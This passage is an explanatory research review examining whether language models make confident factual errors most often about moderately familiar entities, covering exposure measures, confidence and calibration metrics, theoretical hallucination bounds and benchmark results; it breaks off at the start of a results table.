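# Whether language models make more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones

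## What does the claim say, and how are familiarity and confidence measured?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It picks up many facts in training, so people can ask it factual questions without giving it a document that contains the answer. Models answer much better about famous people, places and works than about obscure ones. When they fail, they often give a wrong answer as fluently and with as little hedging as a right one. This is a common form of what researchers call hallucination.

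The claim is that language models make confident errors most often about moderately familiar entities, those that appeared in the training text often enough for a model to recognise them but not often enough for it to learn much about them. An entity is any named thing that a question is about, and its exposure is how often it occurred in the model's training text.

Asking a model for the birthplaces of four athletes, one of them invented, illustrates the claim. Pelé is the famous case. Many texts give his birthplace, Três Corações, so a model should answer correctly and confidently. Stan Coveleski, a Hall of Fame baseball pitcher of the 1910s and 1920s, can represent the moderately familiar case. A model may well link his name to baseball and Pennsylvania without having learned that he came from Shamokin. The claim predicts a plausible but wrong answer, such as "Scranton", given without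 hedging. The third athlete is a real footballer with a few seasons in a regional league and a two-line encyclopedia entry, and the fourth, Tadeo Varnquist, is invented. According to the claim, the model will more often hedge or decline to answer about these two because it has little or nothing to recognise.

Let E be the share of all questions at a given level of exposure that a model answers confidently but wrongly. The claim is that E is higher for moderately familiar entities than for either famous entities or unseen ones (those absent from the training text). A stronger version adds that E is also higher for moderately familiar entities than for the least popular real entities (the tail). Hardly anyone disputes the comparison with famous entities, so the argument is about the other two. Dividing by all questions, rather than by wrong answers, affects the result. The share of wrong answers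 that are confident could rise with familiarity even as E falls, because the total number of wrong answers could fall faster than the number of confident ones.

### Recognising a name without the fact

The claim assumes that a model can recognise a name without recalling the correct fact about it. Recognition is any internal or behavioural sign that the name is familiar to the model, and recall is producing the fact from its own parameters. One can occur without the other because they depend on different text. Every box score that mentions Coveleski can make his name more familiar, but the model can learn that he was born in Shamokin only from the few texts that mention both.

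Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that accuracy on quiz questions correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents mentioning the subject alone. A name can therefore appear very often in a model's training data without the model learning the fact in question.

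*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines when a linear map can turn a model's internal vector for a subject (Miles Davis) into its vector for the answer (trumpet). It scores each map by how often an edit based on it switched the model's answer to a chosen alternative. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own count and 0.59 for the answer's. The maps became nearly perfect above an average of about 1,000 joint occurrences in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and about 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter one. So the number of mentions that makes an entity "moderately familiar" probably depends on the model, and the same entity could count as moderately familiar for a small model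 but very familiar for a larger one.

Recall also depends on the wording of the question, so some errors that look like missing knowledge are failures to retrieve a fact the model does hold. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model that accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) changed only the name in the question. Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, 23.7% of such pairs of questions were answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other.

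A model's familiarity with an entity also doesn't establish that its answer is correct. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, describes an earlier study of Polish models in which activity at the last word of the question separated well-known from invented names almost perfectly but predicted much less well whether the answer would be correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its output is true.

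### Stand-ins for exposure

Most developers do not publish their training text, and counting entities in the text that is public takes a great deal of computing, so researchers use substitutes for these counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from the public database Wikidata, and ranked each question's subject by monthly Wikipedia page views. The paper justifies this choice by the computing required and the secrecy of corpora such as GPT-3's, and acknowledges that page views change over time and may not match how often people discuss an entity on the web. Another substitute is the number of sitelinks, roughly how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article on the entity. In a pilot on 336 Polish entities, Brzezinka found sitelinks and page views interchangeable.

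Direct counts measure a model's exposure to an entity more closely, though they have errors of their own. He et al. indexed Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus used to train OLMo, searched it for every known name of each entity and summed the hits. About two-thirds of the English-named entities they examined occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) refines the method by summing the counts for all of an entity's names up to each training checkpoint, which measures the model's exposure during training as well as at the end.

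String searches still have errors: a search for "Buffalo" can return passages about both the city and the football team, and it misses mentions that say only "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels each mention in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones, with the entity it refers to. Retrieval using these labels stayed above 97% precision, while the precision of string-based retrieval fell as low as 27%.

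The last measure of familiarity is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer, which comes closest to measuring exposure to the fact. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 such documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% or so were no use. Their counts agreed closely across five corpora (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), which suggests that a count from one public corpus can serve fairly well for a model trained on another.

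Popularity scores and page views are easier to obtain than counts of an entity's mentions in a corpus, but published figures for how well they track those counts differ widely. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.814 between popularity and counts in The Pile, a public training corpus, for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports 0.351 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, a much smaller body of text in which rare entities would hardly appear. Even the higher figure includes some odd entries. For example, the first paper lists "Dark Souls (video game)" among its least popular concepts, with a popularity of 27 and 49 occurrences.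 The game is well known, so both numbers presumably refer to that exact title rather than to the game.

The most direct test comes from Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two OLMo models, and compared exposure with page views for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The correlation averaged 0.755, but the sample included only the 200 most exposed and the 200 least exposed entities of each type. A ranking that separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would already score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.41 for the most exposed entities and 0.10 for the least exposed. These two figures somewhat understate the relationship, because a narrow range lowers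 any correlation.

Page views reliably separate famous entities from obscure ones but poorly rank entities of similar fame, and this study did not test them on the moderately familiar entities that the claim is about. Random sorting errors would tend to flatten a real peak in confident errors at moderate familiarity, because entities from either side would end up in the middle group. The effect of systematic mismatches is harder to predict, as when an athlete's page has many readers this year but little was written about the athlete in earlier years.

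Familiarity can also be measured by asking the model which of two entities is more popular. When Mozafari and colleagues did this with the larger OLMo model, the resulting ranking matched exposure slightly better than page views did, scoring 0.795. Among sparse entities, the ranking scored 0.31 and page views scored 0.10. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.70 between page views and internal signs of familiarity across 22 models.

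Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequency from their linear maps. Their estimates of how often an answer entity occurred were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their estimates of how often the subject and answer occurred together were barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in the training data of the model GPT-J, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question concerned Prince William and 131 when it concerned Prince Harry.

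### Why an invented name is not quite an unseen entity

To test the lowest level of familiarity, researchers ask about entities that do not exist. Brzezinka built 240 Polish names and screened them by exact page lookup and full-text search. He also matched their length to that of the real names, because fake names break into more tokens and a detector could use that difference to identify them. He checked this with the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Token count alone separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57.

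Even a well-made invented entity differs from a real one that was absent from a model's training data. The parts of its name are familiar, and a model can use them as hints: "Tadeo" suggests the Spanish-speaking world and "Varnquist" suggests Scandinavia. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that models can guess some relations, such as nationality, from the name alone. It also notes that in another question set, the names of many obscure subjects contain the answer, as with the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. Checking a string against public pages also cannot prove that it never occurred in a private training corpus.

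Invented names are also scored differently from real names the model hasn't seen. Tadeo Varnquist has no birthplace, so any city is an error and the only right response is to say that the person is unknown. With an unseen real footballer, a lucky guess would count as correct. All else being equal, invented names therefore make results at the bottom of the familiarity scale look slightly worse than they would with real unseen names. But a model may have learned to answer less readily when a name looks made up, which would make those results look better.

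### Four readings of confidence

The first reading is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer as it writes it. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, average it over the tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i})$$

Here T is the number of tokens, and each term is the probability of one token given those before it. Suppose "Scranton" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98. The average is 0.74, but the probability of the whole word is 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. Averaging overstates confidence in the name because the second half of a name is nearly certain once the first half is there. In multiple-choice tests such as those of Abdallah and colleagues, confidence is the probability of the chosen option. With four options whose probabilities sum to one, this is at least 25%, however little relevant information the model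 has.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. Agreement across samples comes from asking the model the same question many times with some randomness in its output. If nine out of ten answers are "Scranton", agreement is 90%. The attempt rate measures willingness to answer. It is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. Abstaining means declining to answer or saying that the answer or the entity is unknown.

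Some studies also train a small classifier on a model's internal states. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) uses one that predicts, from the question alone, whether the model's answer will be right. This prediction is useful for studying recognition, but it is the researcher's forecast about the model, and users never see it.

These measures can disagree about the same answer. If a model spreads its probability over "Shamokin", "Shamokin, Pennsylvania" and "the town of Shamokin", each wording looks uncertain even though all the samples mean the same thing. For an invented athlete, ten samples might name ten different cities, each in a flat declarative sentence. Agreement is then minimal, but someone reading only one of the answers would see no doubt in it. Stated confidence is itself generated text, and Ni and colleagues observe that models not specially trained to state their confidence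 often do so inaccurately.

Willingness to answer depends heavily on how developers trained a model to behave. Of the twelve models Brzezinka examined, only Gemma-4-12B refused on its own, and he could raise or lower its refusal rate by changing a single internal direction. A model that never declines attempts every question, so its attempt rate gives no information about its confidence. A peak in errors under one measure of confidence may not appear under another, so "confident error" means little unless a study specifies the measure and, if it is numerical, the threshold.

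### Calibration, the confidence gap and ECE

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The simplest summary of calibration is the confidence gap, which is the mean confidence of a group of answers minus their accuracy. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on that group.

The gap can hide errors that cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the absolute difference in each bin:

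$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A made-up set of 100 answers in three bins shows the steps.

| Answers in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
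| 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15. Mean confidence over the whole set is 0.69 and accuracy is 0.58, so the confidence gap is 0.11. The gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the first bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two. If the last bin holds every answer above a threshold of 0.8, the set contains 15 confident errors, or 15% of all questions.

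Neither summary measures how often a model makes confident errors, which is what the claim is about. Suppose a model is right about obscure entities 5% of the time and always 40% confident. The gap is 0.35, but no answer passes the 0.8 threshold. For moderately known entities, the model might be right 60% of the time and always 85% confident. The gap is then only 0.25, but 40% of its answers are confident errors. Evidence that overconfidence is greatest for the least familiar entities would therefore not by itself refute the claim.

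### The rival expectation

On the simpler view, confident errors should become steadily more frequent as exposure falls and be most frequent for unseen entities, because facts about rare entities are harder to learn. Much of the support for this view comes from results on accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues and *When Not to Trust Language Models* both found that accuracy rises with exposure or popularity. If a model answers every question in the same assured tone, all its errors are confident ones, so they increase steadily as accuracy falls. Confident errors can peak at moderate familiarity only if, below that level, confidence or willingness to answer falls faster than accuracy.

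Those two studies cannot show which view is right. Both graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted answers, so "I don't know" about an obscure footballer counted the same as a made-up birthplace. Neither study reaches the bottom of the familiarity scale either. PopQA takes its entities from Wikidata, so all of them are real and on record, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant documents because a count of zero probably meant a mistake in matching names.

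## When would confident errors peak in the middle of the range?

A short calculation shows how fast a model's willingness to answer must fall, as entities become less familiar, for its confident errors to peak in the middle. Let f be an entity's familiarity, a(f) the attempt rate at that level, and k(f) the accuracy of the answers the model does give. Suppose for simplicity that the model either abstains or answers without hedging, so that every wrong answer is a confident error. The share of all questions that end in a confident error is then

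$$E(f) = a(f)\,\bigl(1-k(f)\bigr)$$

As familiarity rises, the model answers more questions, which raises E, and gets more of its answers right, which lowers E. The slope of E is a'(1 − k) − ak', where a' and k' are the rates at which a and k change with familiarity. Dividing by a(1 − k) shows that E rises only while

$$\frac{a'}{a} > \frac{k'}{1-k}$$

The left side is the proportional growth in attempts, and the right side is the proportional fall in the error rate among attempts. E peaks in the middle if attempts grow faster than the error rate falls at low familiarity, and more slowly than it falls at high familiarity.

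If a model answers every question, as some nearly do, a is always 1 and E is 1 − k, so E has no peak in the middle of the range as long as accuracy rises with familiarity.

The same formula works for numerical confidence if a is the share of questions that the model answers with confidence above a threshold and k is the accuracy of those answers. Confident errors can then peak in the middle of the range even if the model answers every question. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 40% confident in every answer about obscure entities, 85% confident in every answer about moderately familiar ones and 99% confident in every answer about famous ones. With a threshold of 80%, it makes confident errors on 0%, 15% and 1% of the questions in these groups, respectively. A small peak at a high threshold is therefore not evidence of poor calibration.

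### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Entities | Attempt rate (a) | Accuracy among attempts (k) | Error among attempts (1 − k) | Confident errors per question (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rare | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Moderately familiar | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Famous | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Out of 100 questions about moderately familiar athletes, this model answers 90 and gets 54 wrong. Out of 100 about invented athletes, it answers 10 and gets all of them wrong. Confident errors per question therefore peak in the middle of the range, although the error rate among attempts falls steadily from 100% to 5% as familiarity increases. A study that reported only errors among attempts would find no peak in this model.

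E rises between rare and moderately familiar entities because attempts grow by a factor of 1.8 while the error rate among them shrinks by a factor of only 1.5. E then falls sharply between moderately familiar and famous entities because attempts grow by a factor of only 1.1 while the error rate shrinks by a factor of 12.

The peak can easily disappear, because an attempt rate can't exceed 1. If the model answered more than 60% of the questions about rare entities instead of 50%, with the same accuracy, it would make confident errors most often about rare entities. Every answer about an invented entity is wrong, so E equals the attempt rate for those questions. That rate would have to pass 54% for the model to make confident errors more often about invented entities than about moderately familiar ones. Researchers can test this part of the claim by comparing how often a model answers questions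 about invented entities with how often it gives wrong answers to questions about moderately familiar ones.

### Confidence gaps and shares of all errors

The confidence gap can peak at a different level of familiarity from E. Suppose researchers make the same model answer every question, its accuracy in each group stays at k, and its mean confidence is 0.30 for unseen entities, 0.60 for rare ones, 0.85 for moderately familiar ones and 0.97 for famous ones. Subtracting k gives gaps of 0.30, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.02. The model is most overconfident about rare entities, although its confident errors per question peak among moderately familiar ones when it is free to abstain. Some of its overconfidence is in answers it would normally have withheld.

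Users also ask about some entities more often than others. Suppose 1% of their questions concern unseen entities, 9% rare ones, 30% moderately familiar ones and 60% famous ones. Multiplying each share by that group's error rate gives the group's contribution to the overall error rate. The last column lists these contributions for a second model that has the same accuracy but answers every question.

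| Entities | Share of questions | Share of all errors, model that abstains | Share of all errors, model that always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Rare | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Moderately familiar | 30% | 69% | 60% |
| Famous | 60% | 13% | 10% |

The error rate of the model that always answers doesn't peak in the middle. The model is wrong about 90% of rare entities and 60% of moderately familiar ones. But moderately familiar entities account for 60% of its errors, because users ask about them more than three times as often. Someone who logged a chatbot's mistakes could easily conclude that it is most likely to be wrong about moderately familiar entities, when it just gets more questions about them. Testing the claim requires the number of questions asked at each level of familiarity as well as the number of errors.

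### Mentions of a name and statements of a fact

So far f has stood for familiarity in general, but a model's exposure to an entity differs from its exposure to each fact about that entity. Suppose a training corpus mentions Stan Coveleski 200 times, saying 60 times that he was a pitcher but only twice where he was born. The model's familiarity with him is the same whether it is asked about his position or his birthplace, and it could answer both questions with equal confidence but get only the position right.

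This difference is one reason to expect confident errors to peak in the middle of the range. If how often a model answers depends on mentions of the name, and its accuracy depends on statements of the fact, attempts can rise well before accuracy does. This explanation holds only if a familiar name makes the model answer even when it lacks the fact, which has to be tested.

A model can see an athlete's name far more often than the athlete's birthplace, for example if each mention of the athlete independently has a 1% chance of giving the birthplace.

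| Mentions of each athlete | Athletes whose birthplace never appears | Athletes whose birthplace appears exactly once | Birthplace statements that are the only one for that athlete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 27% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with 100 mentions each, more than a third of these athletes have no birthplace in the text for the model to learn. Real text is less even, since biographies usually give a birthplace, box scores never do, and websites copy each other. The last column is always close to the share of athletes whose birthplace never appears. The best-known theoretical account of why language models hallucinate starts from this near-match.

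### The lower bound from facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the Good–Turing estimate of how much a sample leaves out. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large body of text are each the only one about a particular person, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays have not yet appeared.

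A model that imitates the text closely should therefore devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has not seen. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false, even if the training text contains no errors. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model could still get those particular facts right.

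The original argument covered text generated without a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to training text that includes answers such as "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. The second term depends on how many plausible wrong answers each question c has. A birthday question has 364, so the term is about 0.005. The third term allows for chance in the sample. It is also about 0.005 with a billion examples, but with a million it is 0.12, which would remove more than half of a 20% singleton rate. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration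 by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more likely responses with how often those responses occur in the training data.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training data badly, so δ would be large and the bound would imply nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. They also show that at least one calibrated method has an error rate close to sr, so no general argument of this kind could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

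The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the training data has no errors, that questions occur in use as often as in training, and that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. Birthdays roughly fit the last assumption, but birthplaces fit it less well, because a model that links Coveleski to Pennsylvania has far fewer towns to choose from and will sometimes guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts that are mildly systematic, and that features of real text might lower the minimum error rate.

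Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could escape the original bound by giving up calibration. They show that escape depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation, and that poor calibration alone isn't enough. Under conditions like Kalai and Vempala's, a model that gives such statements any probability will very probably hallucinate, however large its training corpus. The framework counts a statement as true if it could have come from the same source as the training data, and it doesn't include questions.

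Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models produce more false statements when more of their training facts appear exactly once. They used simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of one-off facts by changing how often statements repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with an error rate well below the share of one-off facts. In fine-tuned transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, repeating a small part of the training examples significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight set-ups, by up to 40%. These experiments support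 a link between one-off facts and false output across a whole corpus, but they did not compare errors about more and less familiar entities within one model.

### What the bound implies about moderately familiar entities

The theorem concerns facts, not entities with familiar names and poorly documented lives. But it can be applied to each row of the athletes table, treated as a separate set of questions. If birthplaces were arbitrary, the samples large and the model calibrated, the minimum error rate would be about 83% for athletes with 20 mentions, 37% for those with 100, 14% for those with 200 and close to zero for those with 2,000. This minimum falls steadily as familiarity rises, as the rival view predicts for errors.

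The share of athletes whose birthplace appears exactly once peaks in the middle, at about 100 mentions. The theorem does not predict that errors peak there too, because it divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of statements, and that ratio is highest for the athletes with the fewest mentions.

The theory could predict a peak in the middle of the range if the training text contained more admissions of ignorance about obscure people. The singleton rate counts only real answers, so many statements like "nobody knows where he was born" would lower the minimum error rate for the people they describe. Kalai and Vempala note that training text rarely contains such admissions, so a model probably learns to abstain mostly in later training.

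For facts that appear several times, the bound is close to zero, and the theory gives no statistical reason for errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast two such cases. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. The paper suggests that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database would. Facts about moderately familiar entities could well be stored unreliably too. The linear maps that Merullo and colleagues studied needed a thousand or more joint occurrences to become nearly perfect, far more than the two or three statements that would bring the bound close to zero. A model may therefore make many errors about facts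 that its training text repeats, but the bound doesn't indicate how many or at what level of familiarity they are most common.

The theorem doesn't cover invented names, because it assumes that questions in use resemble those in training. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no truthful completion, and treat such prompts as a separate cause of hallucination. Their theory therefore can't establish whether a model makes more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones.

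### Why grading rewards guessing

After the first stage of training, developers train models further, partly to reduce false answers, and the bound doesn't prevent this from working. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist because most tests discourage abstaining. A typical test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined used this scoring. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher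 accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

An answer's expected score is positive only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.40, and the model would do better to abstain.

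The threshold also determines where confident errors peak. Suppose the confidence of the model in the worked example equals its chance of being right, which is the same for every question in a group: 0 for unseen entities, 0.10 for rare ones, 0.40 for moderately familiar ones and 0.95 for famous ones. If the model answers only when its confidence exceeds 25%, it abstains on unseen and rare entities and makes confident errors on 60% of questions about moderately familiar entities and 5% of those about famous ones. If the threshold is 50%, it also abstains on moderately familiar entities and makes confident errors only about famous ones. If it answers every question, its error rate falls from 100% for unseen entities to 90%, 60% and 5% for the more familiar groups, with no peak in the middle.

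Tests that reward guessing should therefore make a middle peak less likely, because they raise the attempt rate for obscure entities, where guesses are usually wrong. This pressure is less direct for invented names, because the proof that guessing always scores best assumes that some answer would earn the point, and no birthplace would be correct for Tadeo Varnquist. A model that learned to guess about obscure real athletes might still guess about him if it couldn't tell that he was invented. The argument also covers only what scores best on a test, not how much the tests have changed models' behaviour.

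Kalai and colleagues measured how four leading models of late 2025 responded to SimpleQA. When the models were not told how answers would be scored, Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 99% of the questions, Grok 4 about 96%, GPT-5 about 93% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 67%. Each rate is the model's share of correct answers plus its share of wrong answers, with the latter calculated as the difference between its scores without a penalty and with a one-point penalty. When the models were told that a wrong answer would lose three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

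The study did not sort these results by familiarity, but attempt rates above 90% make a middle peak among real entities unlikely, because nearly all of a model's few abstentions would have to concern the most obscure ones. SimpleQA also contains no invented entities, so a model that answers almost every question in it might still abstain on most questions about people who do not exist.

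## How do accuracy, errors and abstentions change from famous to obscure entities?

To test the claim on real entities, researchers need questions sorted by the entities' popularity and a record of whether a model answered each one correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. The best-known early studies recorded only whether the answer was correct.

### From a database entry to a question

Public databases such as Wikidata and DBpedia store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an answer. For example, one DBpedia triple links the musical *9 to 5* to Dolly Parton through the relation "musicBy". Researchers can turn this triple into a question by putting the title in the template "The music of _ is by whom?", with "Dolly Parton" as the accepted answer. They can use the same template for every other musical in the database, so they can vary the subject's popularity while keeping the wording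 fixed.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) produced 18,171 questions this way from 423 templates. They measured popularity by votes on IMDb for films, ratings on Goodreads for books, citations for academic papers and the number of triples for general-knowledge entities. They then ranked the entities and cut each ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In their example, twelve entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, so each band has a total score of 8. The top entity is the head, the next three are the torso and the other eight are the tail.

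On real data, these bands differ greatly in size. The head of the IMDb ranking contains 767 titles, the middle 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million. A "middle" film is one of the 5,000 or so best known, and a film drawn at random from the tail is almost certainly obscure. If confident errors peaked among films ranked around 20,000th, a random sample of the tail would include hardly any of those films, so the peak would not show.

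### Accuracy by popularity and document count

PopQA covers 16 relations, such as occupation, author and director. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA questions correctly and a 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, they answered 19% and 16% correctly, so GPT-3's lead shrank from ten points to three. Across the ten models tested, larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

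The link between popularity and accuracy also depended on the relation. It was clear for directors but absent for countries, where accuracy was high at all popularity levels, probably because names often reveal the country. A popularity band with many country questions would therefore look easier than it should. Sun and colleagues avoided this by drawing the same number of questions from each template for every band.

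Kandpal and colleagues sorted questions by how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves by looking at how well people answered them. People who could consult the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when given the right paragraph. The low accuracy on rare facts therefore seems to come from what the models had stored rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

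To test whether exposure causes higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They grouped quiz questions by how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and picked 100 questions from each group. They deleted all such documents for the chosen questions and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway.

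This is good evidence that exposure affects accuracy, though the experiment compared only two models. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall. More importantly for the claim, every deleted document about Dante and Florence also contained Dante's name, so the second model had seen less of both the name and the fact. The experiment therefore can't separate recognizing the name from recalling the fact.

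### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make confident errors. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KGHaluBench*. They asked 25 models for 200-word overviews of random Wikidata entities. Each overview had to include three specified facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. An automated filter labelled each response as an abstention, a match with the entity's Wikipedia description, or a hallucination.

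Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the description 38.80% of the time. Llama abstained on 31.20% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma abstained on 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%. A test that counted only matches would rate the two models equal, although Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often. The filter agreed with human judges in 79% of cases, so these percentages are approximate.

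Robertson and colleagues also combined page views and six other statistics into a popularity score for each entity. They used this score to adjust accuracy for the difficulty of the questions. Their main results compare models rather than levels of popularity, so they can't show whether hallucinations peak for moderately popular entities. About 40% of the more capable models' responses had exactly one fact wrong or missing, which suggests that these models often recognise an entity without recalling everything about it.

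Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found a similar difference between leading models of late 2025. They put 6,000 specialist questions on law, health, software and other fields to 36 models and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 both answered 39% correctly. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of those it didn't get right, or about 39% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was correct on 36% of all questions and wrong on about 31%.

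Jackson and colleagues separate errors from abstentions in these results, but break them down by subject area rather than popularity. So neither this study nor the main results of *KGHaluBench* can show at what level of familiarity recent models make most of their confident errors. The older *Head-to-Tail* study reports errors and abstentions separately for each level of popularity.

### Wrong answers from head to tail

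Sun and colleagues told 16 models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and showed them an example where "unsure" was the right answer to a question about an invented country. ChatGPT graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with 98% of its grades in a sample of 840. Wrong answers here are confident errors in the sense that the model answered without hedging when it could have said "unsure". The table gives the results for six of the models as percentages of all questions, in the order head, middle, tail.

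| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
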